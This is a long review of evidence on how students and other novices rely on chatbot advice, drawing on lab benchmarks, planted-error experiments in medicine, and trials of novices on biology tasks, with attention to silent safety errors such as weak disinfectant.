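Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabOPBench*, gave eight models photographs, instrument readings and records from real chemistry and materials laboratories, and asked what was happening or what to do next. The models scored between 28.8% and 45.8% on 756 questions. They were weakest on the work that follows a reaction, where the right decision depends on what the chemist has already done to the sample. Experts found that the three best models erred mainly by misreading the evidence or making a decision that didn't fit it.

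Five undergraduates and five people at PhD level answered 100 of the same questions. The undergraduates averaged 31.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, and the PhD group averaged 45.9%. Seven of the eight models beat the undergraduate average. The groups are tiny, but the result supports the view that students shouldn't overrule a chatbot on their own judgement alone. It doesn't give them a reason to skip asking someone at PhD level, who can also inspect the experiment directly.

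### From a score to a procedure

Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and say that their scores may not reflect performance on routine adjustments, so the 59.2% score doesn't show that two fifths of everyday bench advice is wrong. A chatbot might get most simple dilutions right and still do badly on their benchmark. Nobody can calculate the error rate for ordinary questions from the rate for hard ones without knowing what students ask, and benchmark authors generally don't try to match that mix of questions.

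An average score also hides how errors are distributed across protocols. Suppose two models each average 60% on 100 protocols, where each protocol is marked on ten requirements. The first model writes 60 perfect protocols and 40 that score zero, while the second meets six of the ten requirements every time. If a procedure needs all ten to work, the first model's users succeed with 60 protocols and the second model's users with none. When marking gives partial credit, readers can't tell these cases apart unless the researchers also publish the scores for each task.

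Asking an AI the same question several times raises a similar difficulty. When Sivakumar and colleagues counted only the best of ten answers from Claude Opus 5, the model still lost about a quarter of the marks, and a user would do that well only by picking out the best answer. An experienced scientist might manage this, but a beginner would have ten protocols to read and no better idea of which to follow.

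Benchmark questions also usually contain the information the model needs. For LabOPBench, for instance, experts removed or revised any item that lacked enough evidence for an answer. A student who asks about a spill or a centrifuge may leave out the detail that determines the answer, so benchmarks could overrate how well a chatbot would advise her. They could also underrate it, because most allow only one reply. In ordinary use, a chatbot can ask which rotor she has, though it may not always do so.

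Test scores also don't reflect how serious each error is. A wrong answer that might waste an hour usually lowers a model's score as much as one that might send someone to hospital.

Most troubleshooting benchmarks also leave out errors that cause no noticeable failure, which is an important gap for safety. Laurent and colleagues told their question writers to plant errors that would cause an "unambiguous negative result". The question then describes the failed experiment and asks for the cause. Having a definite failure to explain makes the answers easier to mark, but it excludes errors such as using a disinfectant that is too weak.

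### Errors that announce themselves

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a recipe for PCR, a method of copying a stretch of DNA, and the answer omits the enzyme that does the copying. When she runs the product on a gel at the end of the afternoon, the lane is empty. Many mistakes give an empty lane, so she may not know what went wrong, but she knows that something did. She has lost an afternoon and a few reagents.

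She can then describe the result to the chatbot and ask for the cause. This is close to the situation in ProtocolQA2, where the better models were right about 60% of the time. She can also ask a labmate, who has probably had an empty gel recently. The failure gives her a reason to question the recipe and perhaps to trust the chatbot less next time.

A spoiled experiment can still look normal, however. Suppose she measures the protein in her samples by how much light they absorb, and a chatbot tells her to zero the instrument with water when she should use the buffer that the protein is in. If the buffer absorbs light too, every reading will be too high by about the same amount, but the readings will still rise and fall as she expects. She may find the mistake months later, when someone else can't repeat the work, or she may never find it.

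Safety errors can also go unnoticed. Bleach diluted to 0.05% is as clear as bleach diluted to 0.5%, and it still smells of bleach. Even a correct recipe can produce a solution that is too weak, because bleach loses strength in storage. If an old bottle has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, the one-in-ten dilution contains 0.25%, half of Stanford's minimum for most biological material. A chlorine test strip with a suitable range would reveal either problem, but an inexperienced scientist will use one only if she suspects something is wrong.

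The weak disinfectant may lead to a contaminated culture two weeks later. Contamination has many causes, and she is more likely to blame her pipetting or the incubator than a bottle she has since used up.

### Treatments that seem to have worked

Inactivation can fail even when the solution is the right strength, because the treatment may be too short or wrong for the organism. Suppose the student works with *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that is harmless to healthy people, and asks a chatbot how to kill what is left in a tube. It suggests 70% ethanol for ten minutes. That would be reasonable for many growing bacteria, but *B. subtilis* can form spores, and according to standard disinfection guidance, alcohol doesn't kill them. Even if she follows the advice exactly, any spores in the tube will survive, and she won't be able to tell by looking.

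The volume and texture of a sample matter for the same reason. A disinfectant may reach every cell in a thin suspension within minutes but take much longer to get through a clump. Heat takes longer to reach the middle of a large flask than the middle of a small tube. A chatbot that hasn't asked about the sample can give a time that is long enough for the suspension or the tube but too short for the clump or the flask, and the student will see no difference at the end.

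To find out, someone has to do a viability test. They put some of the treated sample into fresh growth medium and wait, usually for at least a day, to see whether anything grows. They do the same with an untreated sample to confirm that the medium can support growth. They also have to remove or neutralise any leftover disinfectant, which might otherwise stop survivors from growing and make a live sample look dead.

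The chance of finding surviving cells depends heavily on how much liquid is tested. Suppose 100 cells survive in 100 millilitres. A 0.1-millilitre sample has only about a 10% chance of containing a survivor, so nine times out of ten nothing will grow. A 10-millilitre sample would contain about ten survivors on average and would almost certainly reveal the problem. A beginner who tested the smaller sample would probably see a clean plate, take it as proof that her method worked, and might use that method for the rest of her project. Professional laboratories have also sent out live samples that they believed were dead.

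### When the first signal is the injury

Some errors become obvious only when it is too late to prevent harm. Suppose a chatbot advises a student to add bleach to a waste bottle to kill the bacteria in it, but the bottle already contains acid from another experiment. Bleach and acid together release chlorine gas. Unlike the weak disinfectant, this mistake won't go unnoticed. The gas may sting the student's eyes and throat within seconds, but by then she is already breathing it.

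A beginner is less likely to recognize the danger of adding bleach to kit waste that contains guanidine, because the bottle may be labeled "lysis buffer" or with a set of initials. She might know not to mix bleach with acid and still pour bleach into the kit waste.

A viability test or a test strip can catch inadequate disinfection before anyone relies on it. With incompatible chemicals, a student has to check before pouring, by reading the label and the safety data sheet. A chatbot could help by asking what else is in the bottle or by mentioning the danger unprompted. The hazard test in LabSafety Bench is the closest measure of this, and the models' average of 52.91% for improper operation is discouraging, even allowing for their age. The test was also easier than a real conversation in one respect, because the models were given a full description of the scene and asked directly to list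 its hazards, whereas a student may ask only how much bleach to add.

Users can also complain about a recipe that failed, and developers can use those complaints to improve a model. Hardly anyone will complain about a disinfectant that was too weak or a sample that was still alive, because they won't know about it. If developers rely heavily on complaints, we should expect them to correct the errors that spoil experiments sooner than the ones that leave something alive. A student could then see a chatbot's recipes improve every year and reasonably come to trust it more, without learning whether its disinfection advice has improved.

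## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

In planted-error experiments, researchers insert known mistakes into AI advice and count how often people follow them. They do this because testing a chatbot alone can't show what a student will do with a wrong answer. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where doctors, medical students or members of the public judge photographs, scans and short case descriptions.

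### How the design works

Suppose 300 students each have to dilute bleach for a laboratory bench, and researchers randomly divide them into three groups of 100. The first group gets no advice, the second gets a chatbot answer that correctly recommends one part bleach in ten, and the third gets the same answer with the ratio changed to one part in a hundred, which is too weak. Say 30 students in the first group mix the solution too weak, compared with 10 in the second and 80 in the third.

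The wrong answer caused 50 of the 80 weak solutions, because about 30 students would have made the mistake anyway. Subtracting those 30 addresses Schemmer and colleagues' objection that simple counts of bad outcomes include people who would have failed alone. If the researchers had compared only the students given wrong advice with those given right advice, the difference would have been 70. That figure includes both the harm from the wrong answer and the help that the misled students would have got from the right one. Some of the best-known experiments compare wrong advice only with right advice, so their results can look worse.

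Following AI advice is usually sensible, so researchers plant errors in it to distinguish overtrust from reasonable reliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that when advice is good, people who rely less on their own judgement may just be dividing labour efficiently. That explanation fails if the advice is nearly always wrong.

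The errors also have to be believable. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial with physicians, called for subtle errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify, and it put the cases in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern. Some researchers use mistakes that an AI actually made and choose how many each participant sees. Others invent the subject matter so that nobody can know the answer beforehand. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, for instance, 175 university students looked for signs of an invented disease in invented tissue samples.

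### Students with almost nothing to go on

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main clinical rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 worked without explanations, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the last saw misleading ones, which often started from accurate premises but reached a false conclusion.

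Solan's (2026) news report on the trial, *Study*, gives the scores as 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. In the misled group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. The misleading explanations therefore raised the share of all answers that matched the planted error from about 20% to about 64%, an increase of roughly 44 percentage points.

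Licensing questions like these usually have about five options, so someone guessing would score about 20%, and about a quarter of the wrong guesses would fall on any given wrong option. The unaided students' results matched this almost exactly, so they seem to have known almost nothing about these questions, much like a beginner who has never made a disinfectant. Because they started so low, the fall from 21% to 9% understates how much the explanations influenced them.

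The small benefit of correct explanations is harder to explain. Students who so readily followed wrong explanations should have followed correct ones too, which would have raised their scores well above 23%. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) link the result to evidence that people learn less deeply from fluent, ready-made answers. Shallower learning might explain a poor mark on a later exam, but these students had the explanations while they were answering. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less plainly to an option than the misleading ones did. Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good, but this probably needs a replication before anyone relies on it. The evidence that misleading explanations steer novices is stronger.

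The effect was larger on the most persuasive items, where 82% of the misled students chose the planted answer, compared with 18% of the unaided students. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%. The explanations were either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the researchers say the results may exaggerate the effect of ordinary AI output.

Correct and incorrect explanations raised the students' confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 to 1.90 or 1.92 on a three-point scale. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but misled students were about equally confident either way. A rule such as "look it up if you feel unsure" would therefore have done little to help the misled students catch their mistakes.

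### What a fluent explanation adds

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its recommendations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI's prediction. The AI's mistakes were real, but the researchers selected the images so that each participant received ten correct predictions and two wrong ones.

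Some participants saw only the prediction and how confident the AI was. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from an LLM. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
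|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

More than two thirds of the loss with LLM explanations also occurred when people saw only the prediction. Removing the reasons from a chatbot's answer would therefore solve only part of the problem, at least when people are choosing between two options.

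The participants who read LLM explanations still did better overall, because the AI was right on ten of the twelve images. They gained 13.4 points on the images it got right and lost 21.1 on the two it got wrong, for an average gain of about 7.7 points per image. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once it was right only about 61% of the time. But this average treats all mistakes as equally serious, and missing a melanoma is far worse than sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily.

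The LLM rarely invented features in the photograph. More often, it applied real diagnostic criteria to faint or unclear features. In one case, it mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma and explained that one half didn't match the other. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

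Earlier studies of trained people had similar results. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, and explanations in words led them to rely too much on the AI's advice. Michigan Engineering describes a study in the Journal of the American Medical Association in which explanations didn't reliably help clinicians recognise bad advice. Sarah Jabbour, its first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. A beginner in the lab will often lack the background to do both.

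### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A beginner who recognises that she doesn't know something can stop and ask. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether access to an AI's answer makes people less likely to recognise what they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

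In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect on participants' willingness to admit that they didn't know was just as strong in a later experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search engine's summary does.

Participants with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money depended on the answers, 9.2% of their responses were correct, compared with 27.5% without the AI. The wrong advice must therefore have led some participants to give up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

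In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When money was at stake, participants who had to request the advice asked for it less often, and participants with the AI gave more correct answers. But those with the AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it. In the last experiment, participants with the AI declined 1% of questions without payment and 7% with it, while people without the AI declined 39%.

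Under that payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with the AI and money at stake averaged 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those without the AI. Given that confidence, answering was a reasonable bet for those with the AI. Their problem was overtrust, so a warning that made them less sure of the AI might have changed what they did, while asking them to be more careful might not have.

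A film quiz differs from bench work in ways that could matter. Participants had no colleague to ask, and leaving an answer blank only avoided a small loss. They may also have assumed that a tool provided by the experimenters would work. How often people declined to answer also depended on the set-up. With no AI and no money at stake, the rate was only 17% in the experiment that asked for a confidence rating after each question, perhaps because the rating encouraged guesses. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered the film questions correctly, except for the hardest one, so the figures don't estimate how often today's chatbots mislead people. They show what can happen when the AI's answer is wrong, and the large fall in "I don't know" responses is hard to explain by chance.

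### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues' study of physicians appears to be strong evidence for the value of training. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and asked for their three most likely diagnoses. With the AI, the share who put the right diagnosis first rose by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's interpretation that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, but a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

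However, some of the physicians' apparent resistance could come from the difficulty of their task, which was much harder than the lay people's. Without the AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so their score couldn't have fallen by 21 points. The lay people's score could fall that far because it started at about 70%. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would also have left the score unchanged.

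Xu and colleagues accept that the two groups' results aren't directly comparable, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed a participant as "deferential" if she got answers right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 13 points. Participants with more expertise in skin conditions were also less likely to be deferential.

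That measure doesn't reliably separate deference from ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions on average. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each image would still get all of them wrong, and so count as deferential, roughly 70% to 78% of the time. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had lower unaided accuracy than the others (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The least accurate participants may well rely on the AI most, but they would be more likely to count as deferential even if they ignored it.

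An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) avoids the low starting point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

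| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a supervisor could not have told from those results which group would cope best with a wrong one. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. The fall in accuracy is measured from ratings made with correct suggestions, so part of it comes from losing good advice. Some of the mammograms might also have been difficult without any suggestion.

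Training in AI doesn't remove the risk either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references, but did not have to. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

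Blinded reviewers scored each physician's diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its accuracy on the flawed cases was about 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger.

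Every physician in the trial worked with AI, so the 11.6-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help that the second group would have got from correct advice. The trial also had no novices for comparison. It shows that subtle errors can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course, but it doesn't measure how much worse they would have done without that expertise and training. Qazi's group has since tested a nudge intended to reduce such mistakes.

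These experiments suggest that expertise helps but falls well short of full protection against wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The kind of error seems to matter as much as seniority. An experienced biologist who would catch a wrong unit at once might miss an incubation time that is slightly too short.

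### Deciding before looking

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's prediction. Some participants judged each image alone and then looked at the prediction. Others saw the prediction first and then judged the image again with it hidden.

By the second round, final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and physicians alike. More participants tended to be deferential when they saw the AI first. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but after adjustment for other factors the difference could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who read LLM explanations. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. That conclusion seems too strong, given the similar final accuracy and the weakness of the deference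 measure.

A scenario experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a clearer effect. Participants who saw misleading AI advice before making a judgement had 0.58 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who worked without AI. Those who made their own judgement before seeing the misleading advice did about as well as the group without AI. Good advice raised accuracy above the no-AI level whether participants saw it before or after making a judgement. The group that judged first could also review its answers, and the group without AI may not have had the same kind of opportunity, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

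The trainee teachers presumably had views on the scenarios, but the student with the spill had no first answer to commit to. Guessing first might still help her a little, because if her guess differed from the chatbot's answer, she could decide to check a reliable table.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) also had people answer before consulting AI, but they planted no errors. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Students who had done poorly at first benefited most.

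Students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues regard this as consistent with automation bias, because the students didn't seem able to tell helpful influence from harmful. A simpler reading is that students who changed their rankings after using a chatbot would naturally call it influential, and they had no answer key to check whether the change was an improvement. The study also had no comparison group, so some students might have improved just by thinking about the case a second time. Still, the results from these 26 students suggest that a tool can raise a class's average accuracy while making some students less accurate.

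### Good advice that goes to waste

People can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that has the right answer. Bean and colleagues ran a trial of this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what the underlying condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants had an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use any source they liked.

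When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. They did no better than the control group on either measure. People in the control group could use any sources they chose, so the LLMs were no improvement on what people would normally use, though they may still have been better than nothing.

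Some participants may have under-relied on the model by ignoring a correct suggestion, but others may have left out an important symptom, received a poor answer and followed it. A beginner in the laboratory who doesn't think to mention her centrifuge's rotor faces the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues attribute the failure to the interaction between people and models, and report that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted it. The models tested are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions.

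In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. They must have accepted much of its good advice and corrected at least some of its mistakes. These students had medical training and a well-defined diagnostic task, so they probably knew better than the public what information to give the model and which of its suggestions made sense. A chemistry student moving to cell culture might fall somewhere between the public and these medical students.

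Rejecting correct advice also matters when choosing a remedy. Teaching students only to distrust chatbots could prevent some wrong dilutions but also lead them to reject many correct ones. Planted-error experiments can measure this effect only if they also include good advice, and Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that gave almost none.

### From the screen to the bench

A laboratory can't use these experiments to predict how many mistakes to expect, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. Nearly all the film answers were wrong, as were half the recommendations in Qazi's flawed set, 12 of the 50 mammogram suggestions and two of the 12 predictions for moles. To estimate harm at the bench, someone would have to multiply the chatbot's real error rate on students' questions by the share of errors that students follow. The experiments give a rough estimate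 of that share for medical tasks, but nobody has a good figure for the error rate.

The two numbers may also depend on each other, because people tend to watch a system less closely when it is reliable. That should happen only if they can tell how reliable it is. The students who read misleading explanations were no less confident than those who read correct ones, so even a very high error rate doesn't necessarily make people wary.

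In real work, more steps also come between the advice and the outcome. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual clinics, tested whether software could distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The software did little better than chance, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the trial included no planted errors, and if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, the notes would have looked alike even if the physicians had relied on it.

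Supervision may also affect overtrust. Ong and colleagues contrast Teng's trial with a 12-month study of 372 senior medical students who used AI on clinical rotations under experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported better understanding of AI and stronger critical thinking. These self-ratings are weak evidence that the students would catch a wrong answer. Still, new laboratory members often have someone nearby who can question what they are about to do, and almost none of the experiments allowed for this.

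A bench question can also be easier to settle than a diagnosis. A student can look up the right strength for bleach in a table, but a lay person has no such reference for whether a particular mole is melanoma. Laboratory errors should therefore be easier to catch, if the student checks. Access to a good source isn't enough by itself, though, since Qazi's physicians had reference material available throughout and still did worse with flawed advice.

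The largest difference between these experiments and bench work is physical feedback. A participant diagnosing written cases can follow one bad answer after another without seeing a consequence. At the bench, a mistake such as the missing PCR enzyme shows up the same day, and a student who has lost a few afternoons will probably start to check the AI's advice. For errors of that kind, the experiments probably overstate how long overreliance lasts. Silent errors give the student no feedback, so the medical results are a better guide to those. After a term of bench work, the same student might double-check every PCR recipe from the chatbot and still use its disinfectant recipe without checking it.

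## Trials with novices on biology tasks

Participants in most of the medical experiments only had to choose an answer, but beginners in a laboratory also have to carry out a procedure successfully. In February 2026, two research teams published studies in which novices used real chatbots for biology tasks, one at the bench and one at a computer. Neither team planted errors, so participants saw only the mistakes the models made on their own. Both teams mainly wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology, so they measured success rather than overtrust. Their surveys, chat logs and notebooks still contain a good deal of evidence about how beginners use AI advice.

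### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological science. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

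The tasks used low-risk materials to stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to pipette accurately, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked.

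This is much closer to a student's situation than a quiz about moles or films. The main difference is that participants had no labmate to ask, since they were given safety training but no technical help. Hong and colleagues report that earlier hands-on studies were rare and either had no more than ten participants or covered short tasks.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

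The separate tasks are more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the share of each group that succeeded:

| Task | LLMs and internet | Internet only | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | Accuracy of a set of dye dilutions |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | Number and share of living cells |
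| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | Sequence and quality of the finished DNA |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | Amount of virus |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | Closeness to the true concentration |

Cell culture was the only task where the difference between the groups came close to being statistically clear. Participants with LLMs succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of participants with LLMs succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. That gap would be unusual by chance, but the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks. Pooling the results, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

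### Fast answers and wrong parts

Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. DNA assembly was harder for the models because they had to analyse sequences and recommend particular pieces of DNA and reagents. They frequently got these wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

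People with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but both groups requested the right materials at similar rates. The LLMs seem to have sped up the decision without improving it. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found the LLM group ahead on all but one, the final completion of the DNA assembly task. A beginner who starts quickly and keeps moving may well feel that the advice is good, even if the plan was wrong from the start.

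A wrong DNA sequence is also hard to catch by reading. A concentration in the wrong unit looks odd to someone who knows the usual range, but even an experienced biologist can't look at several thousand letters and see that two ends won't join. She would simulate the assembly in software before ordering anything. A beginner could do the same if she knew that people did, so the expert's protection against this kind of error is mostly a habit of checking.

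Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that LLMs process). Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. The estimate slightly favoured heavy users, but the uncertainty range ran from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Participants whose cells kept dying may also have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit. The finding is evidence against a simple rule that more AI help produces better results, but it doesn't show whether heavy users followed more wrong advice than light users did.

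Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video is better than text at conveying things such as sterile technique and what healthy cells look like. This is plausible, but the ranking is weaker evidence against LLMs than it seems. The internet group had no LLM to rate, and the LLM group may have split its approval among several models, so that no single model ranked above YouTube.

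### What participants actually put in the tube

The similar rate of correct requests made the models' mistakes seem fairly harmless. In the LLM group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA assembly task, and 56 were recorded as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made both of the required DNA products. The other 44 seemed to know what to do but lack the practical skill to do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tested that interpretation. The team reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records and analysed their conversations with the LLMs. It focused first on a part of the task that needs no bench skill, in which participants had to work out from the sequences which of 17 DNA fragments would fit together and by what method. An LLM with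 enough information should have been able to help.

Many of the supposedly correct requests turned out to be for several fragments, with the right ones somewhere among them. The reanalysis therefore used the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had combined in their last attempt:

| People in the LLM group who requested materials | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
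| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the 31 might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. People who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the rest. Even so, it is hard to attribute most of the failures to poor bench skills.

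The transcripts showed that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice. Many participants therefore likely followed a wrong recommendation in their experiments, which would count as overreliance. The notebook counts can't establish how many did, because someone might also have misread a good answer or found a bad idea on a website. The counts also cover only the LLM group, and the internet group's success rate was just 18%, so most people failed the task with or without a chatbot.

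The extra fragments are harder to interpret. A participant might have requested several because she doubted the chatbot and wanted insurance, or just because it was easy. Either way, having the right fragment didn't help anyone who then used another one. Measuring only what participants request, or what students write down as an answer, can miss later overreliance.

These were mid-2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poor prompts. Coping with poor prompts may matter more to novices, who often leave out information the model needs, as the student with the centrifuge did. According to Hindustan Times, Torres also had the impression that newer models were less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. His group planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. A model that answers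 the old questions correctly should help novices, but how much it helps depends on what they ask and what they do next.

### Answers on a screen

In the computer-based study, LLMs made a large difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, using LLMs for only some of the tasks. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked with or without LLMs on longer programming and design problems, and most worked on only one.

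Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without LLMs to just over 17% with them. This is an increase by a factor of about three and a half; the researchers' figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. On a difficult test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without, while experts without LLMs scored 22.2%.

However, LLMs alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, LLMs alone scored 49.2% and novices using LLMs scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Participants may have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or both, much as members of the public did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Under-relying on a chatbot can therefore greatly lower a beginner's score, at least on questions as hard as these.

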